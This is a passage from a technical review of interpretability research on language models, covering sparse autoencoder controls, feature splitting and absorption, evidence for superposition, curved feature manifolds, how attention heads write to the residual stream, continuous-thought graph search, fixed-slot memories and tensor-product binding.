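These results undermine a common argument for level 3, that latents with clear descriptions must lie along the model's own feature directions. They are less damaging to level 2, because part of the autoencoder was still trained in every control. With a fixed dictionary, the reading matrix could still learn to respond to real features, and the description test depends only on when a latent is active. The third control also leaves directions room to move toward real features, since a direction with an inner product of 0.8 with its starting value can still have an inner product of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting value.

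Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. When five latents could be combined to detect a concept, the controls scored 3.0 to 7.9 percent lower. In Makelov and colleagues' name-completion task, a dictionary fixed at its random values was much worse at controlling the model's answers. The editing scores were also informative at only one of the three places tested, because trained and control dictionaries both scored near 0.5 at the other two.

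People can find meaning in random directions too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that scored highest along different directions in BERT, an older language model. The annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single coordinates and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A description based on the highest-scoring examples therefore doesn't establish even level 1 for the concept it names.

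### Splitting, absorption and residue

A sparse autoencoder can also report too many directions, or overlapping ones, when the underlying features are few and orthogonal. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data that Makelov and colleagues made from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for the two features. Yet over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Researchers call this feature splitting. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names in the completion task was spread over at least ten latents, so counting latents would count this one yes/no attribute as at least ten features. Most of these latents were active on small, separate groups of prompts with no visible theme.

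Splitting makes the count depend on the chosen width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 latents, about four active per direction, it explained 55 percent of the variance. Many of the original directions therefore look like combinations of simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a steadier count from a method that divides the weights of a small language model into simple components. About 6,500 to 7,000 components remained in use when the researchers varied the number available from half the main setting to four times it. But these components are parts of the weights, so counting them doesn't give the number of features in a vector.

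Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with $w_1$ standing for "starts with S" and $w_2$ for "the word is *short*". The vector for "short" is $w_1 + w_2$, and the vector for other words that start with S is $w_1$. If each feature has its own latent, "short" activates both, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. The autoencoder can instead use the second latent to represent $w_1 + w_2$ and keep the first latent off for "short". If the second latent's direction also has length 1, the latent takes the value 1.41, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy.

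*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S was generally accurate (F1 of 0.81) but failed to respond to "short", so a monitor that relied on it would have missed the word. A latent for "short" itself was active instead. According to Shi and colleagues, removing that latent cut the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities), while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. This is level 5 evidence that the latent for "short" carried the missing information about the word's first letter.

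Absorption can also make orthogonal features look superposed. In the two-feature example, the dictionary directions are $w_1$ and $0.71(w_1 + w_2)$. Their inner product is 0.71 although the features themselves are orthogonal, and both latents are easy to interpret. Overlap between dictionary directions therefore doesn't establish that the model's own features overlap, even when the latents are easy to interpret.

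Every dictionary also leaves part of the vector unexplained. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the unexplained share as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

for a dictionary of $n$ latents. This gives 31 percent at 16,384 latents and 22 percent at about a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent. The floor is an extrapolation. It might reflect features that are nearly always active, which a sparse dictionary handles badly, or simply the limits of the method.

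The residue affects how well researchers can trace a model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with sparse approximations and adds back whatever these miss as separate error terms. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, 39 percent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through these error terms. The reconstruction matches the original model's output exactly on a given prompt, which is level 4, but only because it includes the error terms. The reconstruction can't reach level 6 for a computation that runs through them.

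### Evidence from token directions and scaling

Some evidence for superposition doesn't require a dictionary. A language model ends with a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and the inner product of a row with the final vector gives that token's score. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions to represent them. With 50,000 rows of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.015, by the Welch bound. Since the architecture alone guarantees overlap, the question is whether the model gives all tokens usable directions or neglects the rare ones.

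Liu and colleagues' answer uses neural scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as it grows. They trained a version of the 2022 toy model in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^\alpha$. By changing the penalty on the length of the feature directions, they could produce weak superposition, where the network stores only the most frequent features, or strong superposition, where it stores all of them with overlaps. The two cases predict different effects of width:

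- **Weak superposition:** The loss comes from features that the network leaves out. An active value is uniform between 0 and 2, so its average square is 4/3, and the loss is $\tfrac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i$ if the network stores the $m$ most frequent features perfectly. With many more features than dimensions and $\alpha$ above 1, this falls as $m^{-(\alpha - 1)}$.
- **Strong superposition:** The loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, whose average is about $1/m$ for evenly spread directions. The loss therefore falls as $1/m$ over a wide range of frequency distributions. For very steep distributions, the exponent rises towards $2(\alpha - 1)$.

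At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13 percent under weak superposition, but by half under strong superposition.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models and concluded that they show strong superposition. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$, which means that doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the width-dependent part of the loss. Token frequencies in text follow a power law with an exponent near 1. At that value, weak superposition predicts almost no improvement with width, so the measurement fits strong superposition much better.

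Still, the fit is indirect evidence. Wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, so another mechanism could produce a similar exponent. The analysis treats tokens as the features and examines the final matrix, while most of the interesting features would be in the middle layers. The matrix's rows are also reading directions, and overlap between reading directions doesn't by itself establish overlap between the directions that store features. Liu and colleagues' result supports step 3 for tokens at the model's output, but it doesn't include the recovery test of step 4. A more direct test would change the overlaps and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

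Token identity at the input can satisfy the definition of superposition without showing that the model can store many features that are active at once in one vector. Each position holds only one token, so a decoder just has to recognize which of the 50,000 embeddings it has received.

Another method finds directions by measuring their effect on the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) estimated how small changes to a layer's vector alter the chance that the model will produce a given token now or later. This gives one direction per token, so there are again more directions than dimensions. They then approximated the vector for a concept with its 16 best-fitting directions, which captured only 6 to 7 percent of its variance. Shi and colleagues report that exchanging this part between two concepts put the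 second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Exchanging the rest, which held over 90 percent of the variance, did so in 5 percent. These interventions reach level 5, and they show that a dictionary could rebuild most of a vector and still miss what matters for behavior. But the method would produce one direction per token in any model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication outside Anthropic's unreleased models.

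### Circles and curved surfaces

On a rival account, the basic units of a vector often span more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) supports this with circular arrangements of weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the circle's plane had most of the effect of patching the whole layer on questions about adding days or months. This is level 5 evidence for the plane, but not for the claim that the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 small has equally clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 day questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, when random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

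Later work has found curves as well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that represents a character count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder splits such a curve into pieces, with each latent active over a short range of counts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Shi and colleagues report that the dictionaries in that study used far more latents per curve than there are dimensions in the space containing it. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Someone inspecting one latent at a time would see many narrow features and miss the single quantity they represent together.

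One reply to this account is that packing can itself produce a circle. Prieto and colleagues' toy network produced a circle of months by compressing twelve correlated features into fewer dimensions, so the shape alone doesn't show whether the model has one feature or twelve.

The other reply is that circles and curves can themselves be packed. Suppose a vector contains several circular features, each in its own plane. If feature $j$ has angle $\theta_j$ and its plane has axes $u_j$ and $v_j$, then

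$$h = \sum_j \left(\cos\theta_j\, u_j + \sin\theta_j\, v_j\right),$$

where the sum runs over the active features. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 2,048 planes at right angles to each other, but for many more that overlap slightly. With random planes and 50 other active features of length 1, the interference along each axis is typically $\sqrt{50}/64 = 0.11$. This shifts the angle by about 6 degrees. Days are 51 degrees apart, so a decoder that picks the nearest day would almost never be wrong. Months are 30 degrees apart, and it would choose the wrong one about 1.9 percent of the time. Packing therefore works for circles too, though features with many closely spaced values tolerate less interference.

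Curved features make counting ambiguous. If the seven days of the week count as separate features, the circle stores seven features in two dimensions, which is superposition with a packing degree (recoverable features per dimension) of 3.5. If "day of the week" counts as a single feature with two coordinates, there is no packing. The vectors and the model's behavior are the same in both cases, so any claim that a model has more features than dimensions must justify how it counts features.

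### The missing count

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats superposition as one of its "core hypotheses". Shi and colleagues leave open whether superposition describes trained models or is only a useful way of thinking about them. They found no study that reports a packing degree for a trained network.

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 named concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and several supervised methods beat sparse autoencoders. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even for this small model, 500 concepts is less than a quarter of the number needed to show a packing degree above 1. A longer list would also need controls for features that are easy to guess from the wording of the text.

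Some direct evidence against superposition comes from a transformer that forecasts time series rather than from a language model. Yıldırım (2026) trained dictionaries on one site in that transformer. Shi and colleagues report that much of the dictionary stayed inactive, widening it changed performance by only 0.2 percent on average, and changing the main latents barely affected the forecast. Yıldırım concludes that the model doesn't need superposition. That seems plausible for a task with fewer distinct things to represent than language has, but failing to find more features with a dictionary doesn't rule them out. Proving that a vector holds no more features than dimensions would require a limit that applies to every permitted decoder, and even that would cover only the features on the list.

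## Writing content to a token position with attention

An attention head writes a weighted sum of vectors from several positions into the residual stream at the current position. The weights determine how much each source contributes to the sum and whether later layers can separate the sources.

### One write, step by step

Take the text "red car" and a stream of four numbers per token. The first two numbers hold the token's identity, (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "car". The last two start at zero and serve as a role slot for the previous word. A head writes at "car" in five steps:

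1. It scores the sources by comparing the query at "car" with each key. Say the scores are 2.2 for "red" and 0 for "car" itself.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights. Since $e^{2.2} \approx 9$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.
3. The weighted average of the source vectors is $0.9\,(1,0,0,0) + 0.1\,(0,1,0,0) = (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0)$.
4. The value-output map, which here moves the first two numbers into the last two places, turns this into $(0, 0, 0.9, 0.1)$.
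5. The head adds the result to the stream at "car", which becomes $(0, 1, 0.9, 0.1)$.

Elhage and colleagues describe the same computation, but they apply half of the map before averaging and half after. Both halves are linear, so the result is the same.

The vector at "car" now holds its own identity and a nearly clean copy of "red". With equal scores, both weights would be 0.5 and the role slot would hold (0.5, 0.5), an equal mix of the two words. A head needs sharp attention to copy one source, because diffuse attention averages many.

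Copying gets harder as the text grows, because softmax divides the attention weight among all the sources. To get a weight of 0.9, the best source must score 2.2 higher than a single competitor, but 6.1 higher than each of 49 equal competitors and 9.1 higher than each of 999. Because the weights always sum to 1, attention also discards counts. A head that attends only to occurrences of "red" writes the same vector whether the word occurs once or five times, as long as the occurrences have the same vector.

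### What averaging loses

Suppose a head at the full stop of "cats chase dogs." gives each of the three words a weight of 1/3. If $c$, $h$ and $d$ are the vectors that the value-output map produces for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the head writes $(c + h + d)/3$. For "dogs chase cats." it writes $(d + h + c)/3$, which is the same vector, so later layers cannot recover who chased whom from what this head writes.

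Adding a position vector to each word doesn't help. With $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the three positions, the head writes

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(c + h + d) + \tfrac{1}{3}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3)$$

for both sentences. All the words and all the positions are in the sum, but not which word goes with which position. Keeping the pairs together takes role-filler binding. Unequal weights preserve some order, since weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give $0.5c + 0.3h + 0.2d$ for one sentence and $0.2c + 0.3h + 0.5d$ for the other. But a small amount of $c$ could then mean either that "cats" came late or that the feature was weak to begin with.

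The loss is complete only when the source vectors don't yet reflect their context. In later layers, "dogs" after "chase" can have a different vector from "dogs" at the start of a sentence, so the two averages can differ.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much trained models depend on information that order-free averages leave out. They replaced every head's output with a prediction based only on which tokens the text contains and how the head usually treats them, so shuffling the text doesn't change the prediction. In GPT-2, this raised the loss by 2.4 on ordinary text and by 9.2 on prompts that repeat part of a random sequence, where the model has to copy from the right place. They replaced all heads at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer.

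Early in training, however, a similar replacement built from averages over a whole corpus did not change the loss of three Pythia models on real text. The models came to depend on more selective attention only later, around the time they learned to continue repeated sequences.

### Finding a source by position

A previous-token head attends to the token just before its own, so its scores must depend on distance. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how to build one. In their construction, as in the original transformer, the stream at position $i$ contains pairs of numbers $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, each pair with its own frequency $\omega$. The query at position $i$ is simply these pairs. The key at position $j$ rotates its pairs forward by one step, so that they match the pairs of position $j + 1$. For each pair, the inner product is

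$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i - j - 1)\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at $j = i - 1$, the previous token.

With a single pair that turns 36 degrees per position, a head at position 5 gives position 4 a score of 1, positions 3 and 5 a score of 0.81, position 2 a score of 0.31 and position 1 a score of −0.31. If the matrices multiply these scores by 20, position 4 gets a weight of 0.96. The scores from a single pair would repeat every ten positions, so the model needs other frequencies to distinguish positions that are ten apart.

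Rotating the keys by two steps gives a head that attends two tokens back, and any other fixed distance works too. Zhu and colleagues also make the head attend to earlier tokens this way only from tokens of one chosen type. For all other tokens, a large extra term in the query matches the first position, so most of the attention goes there.

These heads can preserve the order that averaging loses. Zhu and colleagues present a directed graph as text, writing each edge as one token for the source node, one for the target node and a marker that closes the edge. Each stream has separate parts for the token's own content, a first buffer, a second buffer and the position. At every edge marker, one head attends two tokens back and copies the source node into the first buffer, while another attends one token back and copies the target node into the second. The buffers are role slots for "source" and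 "target", so an edge from A to B puts A in the first buffer and B in the second, and an edge from B to A reverses them.

The construction needs two heads because each head has only one value-output map, which writes the content of every source token along the same directions. A single head that attended to both nodes would write a mixture of them into one buffer.

Copying whole streams uses up space quickly. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows this in a small model, where each stream starts as the sum of a word vector and a position vector. After one head copies in another token's stream, the sum has four terms. After a second head copies in a stream that also has four terms, the sum has eight, each in its own subspace. If every round doubled the number, ten rounds would produce 2,048 terms, more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.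 A model with many layers therefore has to copy selectively, delete old content or let the copies overlap.

### Several graph nodes in one vector

Zhu and colleagues built their buffers to explain Coconut, a method that trains a model to feed its last output vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. They call such a vector a continuous thought. In their construction, the thought after $c$ steps is

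$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v ,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes that can be reached from the starting node within $c$ steps, and $u_v$ is the direction for node $v$.

Suppose a model is given a graph with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and has to decide whether D or G can be reached from A.

1. The first thought is the direction for A.
2. A second-layer head compares the thought with the first buffer at every edge marker. Two edges start at A, so each gets a weight of about 1/2. The head adds the contents of their second buffers, which gives A + 0.5B + 0.5C.
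3. The MLP removes small amounts of noise and sets every remaining node to the same strength. After normalisation, A, B and C each have strength 0.577.
4. In the next round, four edges match, each with a weight of about 1/4. After the same clean-up, the nodes A to E each have strength 0.447.
5. The model compares the thought with the two candidates. The inner product is 0.447 for D and 0 for G, so it answers D.

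The search follows all branches at once and needs as many steps as the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. The best known method for a fixed-depth model that writes out its reasoning in words takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. Zhu and colleagues don't prove that a faster method of that kind is impossible.

The word "superposition" in their title, borrowed from quantum mechanics, means only that one vector is a sum of several nodes' vectors. Each node's direction is orthogonal to all the others, so the construction doesn't meet the definition of superposition that requires directions to overlap. They note that nearly orthogonal directions would need fewer dimensions. The sum doesn't preserve the nodes' order, but the answer depends only on which nodes are in the set.

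Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model with 768 dimensions on problems that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them, while two-layer models that wrote out their reasoning or used none solved about 75 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. As in the construction, the edge markers in a representative example directed almost all their first-layer attention to their two nodes. The second layer, whose attention they added up over all heads, matched the construction less closely over time:

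| Average attention per edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source node not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Source node reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| On the path to the answer | 2.54 | 1.72 | 2.23 |

At step 1 the model attended strongly to reachable edges in general, but by step 4 it attended mainly to the edge on the correct path. The average of 0.29 for reachable edges includes that edge, so the others received barely more attention than the unreachable ones. This looks more like following one path than holding a whole set of nodes. The training data always showed the correct path, which might explain the preference, but a model trained on randomly chosen nodes from the search frontier developed a similar preference.

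These measurements show what the thoughts contain, but not whether the model needs them. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tests this by deleting the thoughts from models trained with the Coconut method. For GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, this changed the predictions on the same kind of problem by at most 1.0 percent, so those models evidently reached their answers by other means. The test didn't include Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model, which may depend more on its thoughts, since the version trained without them did much worse.

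*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter control that keeps the thought positions and the training schedule but fills those positions with learned vectors instead of the model's own fed-back output. A pattern that also appears in this control is not evidence that the feedback carries a search.

Other results support this. Soft Thinking feeds a model a mixture of word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. According to *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026), later work found that the most probable word in the mixture dominates the model's next prediction. Coconut also didn't benefit from training on additional valid lines of reasoning.

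*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains why training might still preserve several nodes. In a simplified two-layer model of the graph task, the score for matching edges stays bounded during training. This makes softmax less likely to put all the weight on one edge, so the model can keep several branches. Together, these results make a sum of several nodes plausible in small models trained on graphs, but they give little reason to expect one in language models generally.

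### What heads in GPT-2 write

Diffuse heads are common in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Six of its twelve heads spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that fall off exponentially with distance. Their combined output is close to

$$\sum_i a_i\, o(x_i) ,$$

where $a_i$ depends only on the distance to token $i$, and $o(x_i)$ is a fixed vector for the word at that position. This is a bag of tokens: it records which words appeared recently, with more weight on the latest, but very little about their order.

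A bag of tokens is enough to recognise a language, a topic or a style. Some first-layer MLP neurons detect these properties, including one that separates British from American contexts and another that responds to religious text. The formula uses the model's weights and the list of tokens to predict roughly when these neurons are active, without running the model. Its predictions of the exact activations are noisy. It also fixes the current word as "the", which assumes that the current word makes little difference to what the heads attend to.

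The bag can't be a complete record of the words. Each head can write in at most 64 dimensions, so six heads can write in at most 384. The earlier formula for sparse recovery, $2k \ln(d/k)$, gives about 690 dimensions for identifying 50 equally weighted words out of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. A neuron that detects Spanish doesn't need that much detail, because many Spanish words can each contribute a little to the same reading.

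Some other early heads write position instead of words. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token's embedding, and Adler and colleagues found five heads in the second and third layers that write the position into the stream again. For a given word, position accounts for 90 to 99 percent of the variation in what these heads write. The new signal is about as strong as the original or stronger, but it points in mostly different directions, with between 0.2 and 19 percent of its variance in the subspace of the original position vectors.

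Three of the five heads do this by attending mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The marker's vector is the same whichever position attends to it, so the information is in the attention weight. If the value-output map turns the marker into a vector $b$, a head that gives the marker a weight of 0.9 at an early position and 0.6 at a later one writes $0.9b$ and $0.6b$, and the amount of $b$ shows how far into the text the token is. Position accounts for 91 to nearly 100 percent of the variation in this weight. The weight alone explains 23 to 41 percent of the variation in what the heads write, and the rest comes from their attention to other tokens.

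To check whether GPT-2 uses the second signal, Adler and colleagues removed it from the five heads' outputs and left the original position vectors in place. The loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same directions from other second-layer heads and 0.0011 when they removed random directions. The increase was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028. The overall effect is small, but it shows that later layers use something that the original position vectors don't supply.

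Adler and colleagues suggest that the new directions are cleaner because a later head can read the position from them without also picking up the word. They present this as an interpretation, not a measurement. The mechanism also depends on GPT-2 having a position vector in the residual stream for a head to copy. Models such as Gemma 2 have no such vector because they encode position by rotating queries and keys.

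### Writes add instead of overwriting

A head can't replace what a role slot already holds. If the slot contains 0.9 of "red", adding "blue" leaves both words in the slot. To replace "red" with "blue", some component has to add "blue" minus 0.9 of "red", so it must first read how much "red" is there.

Heads in a small four-layer language model do remove earlier writes in this way. One first-layer head, which seems to write positional information, adds a vector that remains almost intact through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then write in the opposite direction. Across 300 texts, they typically cancelled about 90 percent of the original vector. When researchers subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads copy, most of the cancellation disappeared, which shows that the six heads were responding to the earlier write.

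This cancellation complicates a common way of measuring a head's contribution. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers often multiply one head's output by the model's final matrix to calculate its direct effect on the prediction. For the first-layer head, this method gave sizeable effects on words such as "Church" and "State", and the effects stayed the same when the head received unrelated text. They didn't reflect the head's real influence, because later heads had cancelled most of what it wrote. The experiment doesn't show whether the model reuses the cleared directions for anything else.

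Content can also remain in the stream after it has stopped being useful. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines this in small models trained to sort lists. After the first MLP had read the first attention layer's output, deleting that output from the stream removed nothing the models needed for the correct answer. The models still needed the first MLP's own output at the end.

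Useful content becomes hard to separate from everything else summed into the residual stream. A layer can read along chosen directions, but it can't isolate the output of layer 3, for example, unless that output still has directions of its own. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a design that keeps each earlier layer's output separate and uses attention to choose among them.

### Several heads can share one write

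All heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so a model can split the writing of one feature among several heads. If three heads each add 0.3 of a feature, a later layer reads 0.9, and no single head accounts for the whole amount.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a model combining the pieces of a word split into several tokens. Patching one early head closed 17 percent of the gap between the two runs, and patching two others together closed 7 percent. Patching all three closed 39 percent, well above the sum of 24, so testing the heads one at a time would have underestimated their combined effect. Each head's output pointed only slightly towards the vector for the whole word, with an average cosine of 0.053.

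In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues investigated how common such sharing is by training a sparse dictionary of 100,000 features to reproduce what an attention layer in an 18-layer model does. Each feature could move between tokens using any combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features were also harder to interpret, and more of them linked apparently unrelated tokens.

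Layers also share features. A dictionary trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. A restricted dictionary should do somewhat worse even without sharing, so the evidence for sharing is the size of the difference.

### Memories with a fixed number of slots

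In an ordinary transformer, every token keeps its own token slot, and the memory grows with the text. Some newer architectures store the past in a fixed number of memory slots instead. Each memory slot holds a key and a value, like a token slot, but it may combine content from many tokens. With $K_t$ for the table of $m$ keys and $V_t$ for the table of $m$ values at step $t$, a query $q_t$ retrieves

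$$V_t^\top\, \text{softmax}(K_t q_t) .$$

The designs differ mainly in how they write to the slots. *CyFA* (Chen, Yang and Hu, 2026) compares three of the write rules. A sliding window gives each recent token its own slot and discards the oldest token when the slots are full. Bounded-memory attention (ABC) adds each token to all the slots in learned proportions. Gated slot attention (GSA) also fades the old content, keeping a learned share $\alpha$ of each slot and adding a share $1 - \alpha$ of the new token.

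Suppose there are two slots and the values 2, 6 and 10 arrive in turn. For ABC, let the proportions be (1, 0) for the first value, (0.5, 0.5) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. For GSA, let the slots start empty and keep 0.5 and 0.9 of their content at every step.

| Design | Rule for one slot's value $s$ when $v$ arrives | Slots after 2, 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Shift every value along by one slot and store $v$ in the first | 10 and 6 |
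| ABC | $s + \phi v$, where $\phi$ is the slot's proportion | 5 and 13 |
| GSA | $\alpha s + (1 - \alpha) v$ | 6.75 and 1.70 |

The sliding window returns 6 and 10 exactly but has lost the 2. ABC and GSA keep a trace of all three values, but neither has a slot from which a query could retrieve only the 6. An ordinary attention head averages after the query has set the weights, so a sharp query can still single out one token, whereas ABC and GSA mix tokens as they arrive, before any query for them exists.

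One way to reduce this mixing is to organise the slots by age, as Chen and colleagues do. Before each new write, their model shifts the older content along a ring of slots by a learned amount, which leaves more room between tokens that need to stay distinct. At sizes from 400 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their model scored on average 5.7 to 6.9 percentage points higher on recall tasks than Kimi Delta Attention, a strong competitor with the same memory size.

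The other approach corrects old content when it writes. Under the delta rule, a model reads the value $s$ stored under a key and adds $\beta$ times the difference between the new value $v$ and $s$, which gives $s + \beta(v - s)$ for a key of length 1. If the stored value is 5 and the new value is 8, a full correction ($\beta = 1$) leaves 8, whereas plain addition would leave 13. A standard transformer needs separate clean-up heads to read and subtract old content in this way.

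GSA fades old content but doesn't check what a slot already holds. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) add corrections to both of GSA's tables in *Gated Slot Attention-2*, with separate controls for erasing and writing. They report gains over GSA and other models with fixed-size memories, especially on long-text tests, and found that correcting both tables worked better than correcting either alone. These results, like Chen and colleagues', come from the designers' own experiments.

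Li, Ding and colleagues also alternate their layers with sliding-window layers, so recent tokens keep their own slots while older tokens share slots. Attention weights alone are not enough to trace information through such mixed designs. *Sightline* (2026) notes that some hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which carry information from token to token in a fixed-size running state.

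## Keeping several items apart inside one vector

A single vector in the residual stream often has to hold several items, such as the subject and the object of a sentence. A plain sum of features records which features are present but not which belong together. For example, a red square beside a blue circle gives red + square + blue + circle, and a blue square beside a red circle gives the same total.

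Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, usually when discussing the brain. It matters wherever order matters, since 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4 and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P", as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing such relations, and one of the most influential solutions began as a reply to them.

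### Why position tags get lost

The obvious remedy is to add a position tag to each item before summing. This fails when a single head does the summing, as "cats chase dogs" showed, and the reason is general. Let $c_j$ be the content at source token $j$, $p_j$ its tag, $a_j$ its attention weight and $M$ the head's value-output map. Because $M$ is linear, the head writes

$$\sum_j a_j M(c_j + p_j) = M\sum_j a_j c_j + M\sum_j a_j p_j .$$

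With equal weights, neither sum changes when the items trade places. No choice of $M$ or of the tags can alter that.

The exception is a head whose weights differ by position, such as the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used earlier. But repeated words can make these weights ambiguous. The lists "cats, dogs, dogs" and "dogs, cats, cats" both give 0.5 of each word, because 0.3 and 0.2 add to 0.5. Weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 avoid such collisions, since every set of positions then has a different total. For eight items, though, the same pattern makes the smallest weight 1/255, which even slight interference would obscure. Unequal weights can therefore preserve the order of a few items, but they work poorly for many.

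### Separate maps for separate items

Zhu and colleagues' two heads avoid the problem by copying the source and target of each edge into separate buffers. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe the general form of this solution: to store the ordered pair $(x, y)$, apply a different matrix to each item and add the results,

$$r = Ax + By .$$

The two matrices can write to overlapping subspaces and still keep the items apart. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of the whole space and $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. In high dimensions, $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product of $r$ with $Av_i$ gives feature $i$ of $x$ with only a little interference from $y$. Wattenberg and Viégas call each matrix a "slot", in the sense of a role slot, and note that the slots can be in superposition too.

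They also list where the analogy with attention fails. A single head's map has low rank, so it can't carry every feature. Different heads' maps may not be nearly orthogonal, and they may differ little from copying the vector unchanged. Normalisation and other nonlinear steps also complicate the readout.

Each layer multiplies the number of possible maps, because its heads can copy what earlier heads have already copied. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* counts $(H+1)^\ell$ maps after $\ell$ layers of $H$ heads, since content passes through one head or none in each layer. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 maps, which adds to the crowding from repeated copying.

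### Joining content and position before the sum

A model can also combine content with position at each token, before any head adds the tokens together. A nonlinear layer can do this with the same kind of neuron that computes an AND. Let $f$ be the strength of "dogs" at a token, between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The neuron

$$\max(0,\ f + p - 1)$$

outputs $f$ at the first position and 0 everywhere else, so it represents "dogs in first position". With one such neuron for each word and position, a single head can average all the tokens with equal weights and still keep the pairs together. "Cats chase dogs" activates "cats in first position" and "dogs in third position", while the reversed sentence activates two other neurons.

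The neuron's output is exactly $f \times p$. The reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn is also based on multiplying content by position, and it starts from arbitrary vectors for both.

### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of fillers in roles. The string "aba", for example, has "a" in role 1, "b" in role 2 and "a" in role 3. Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. To bind them, one multiplies each entry of $f$ by each entry of $r$, which gives a table of numbers called the tensor product, $f \otimes r = f r^\top$. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

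$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top .$$

To recover the filler of role $j$, one needs a dual vector $u_j$ whose inner product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role vector. Then

$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i\, \langle r_i, u_j \rangle = f_j .$$

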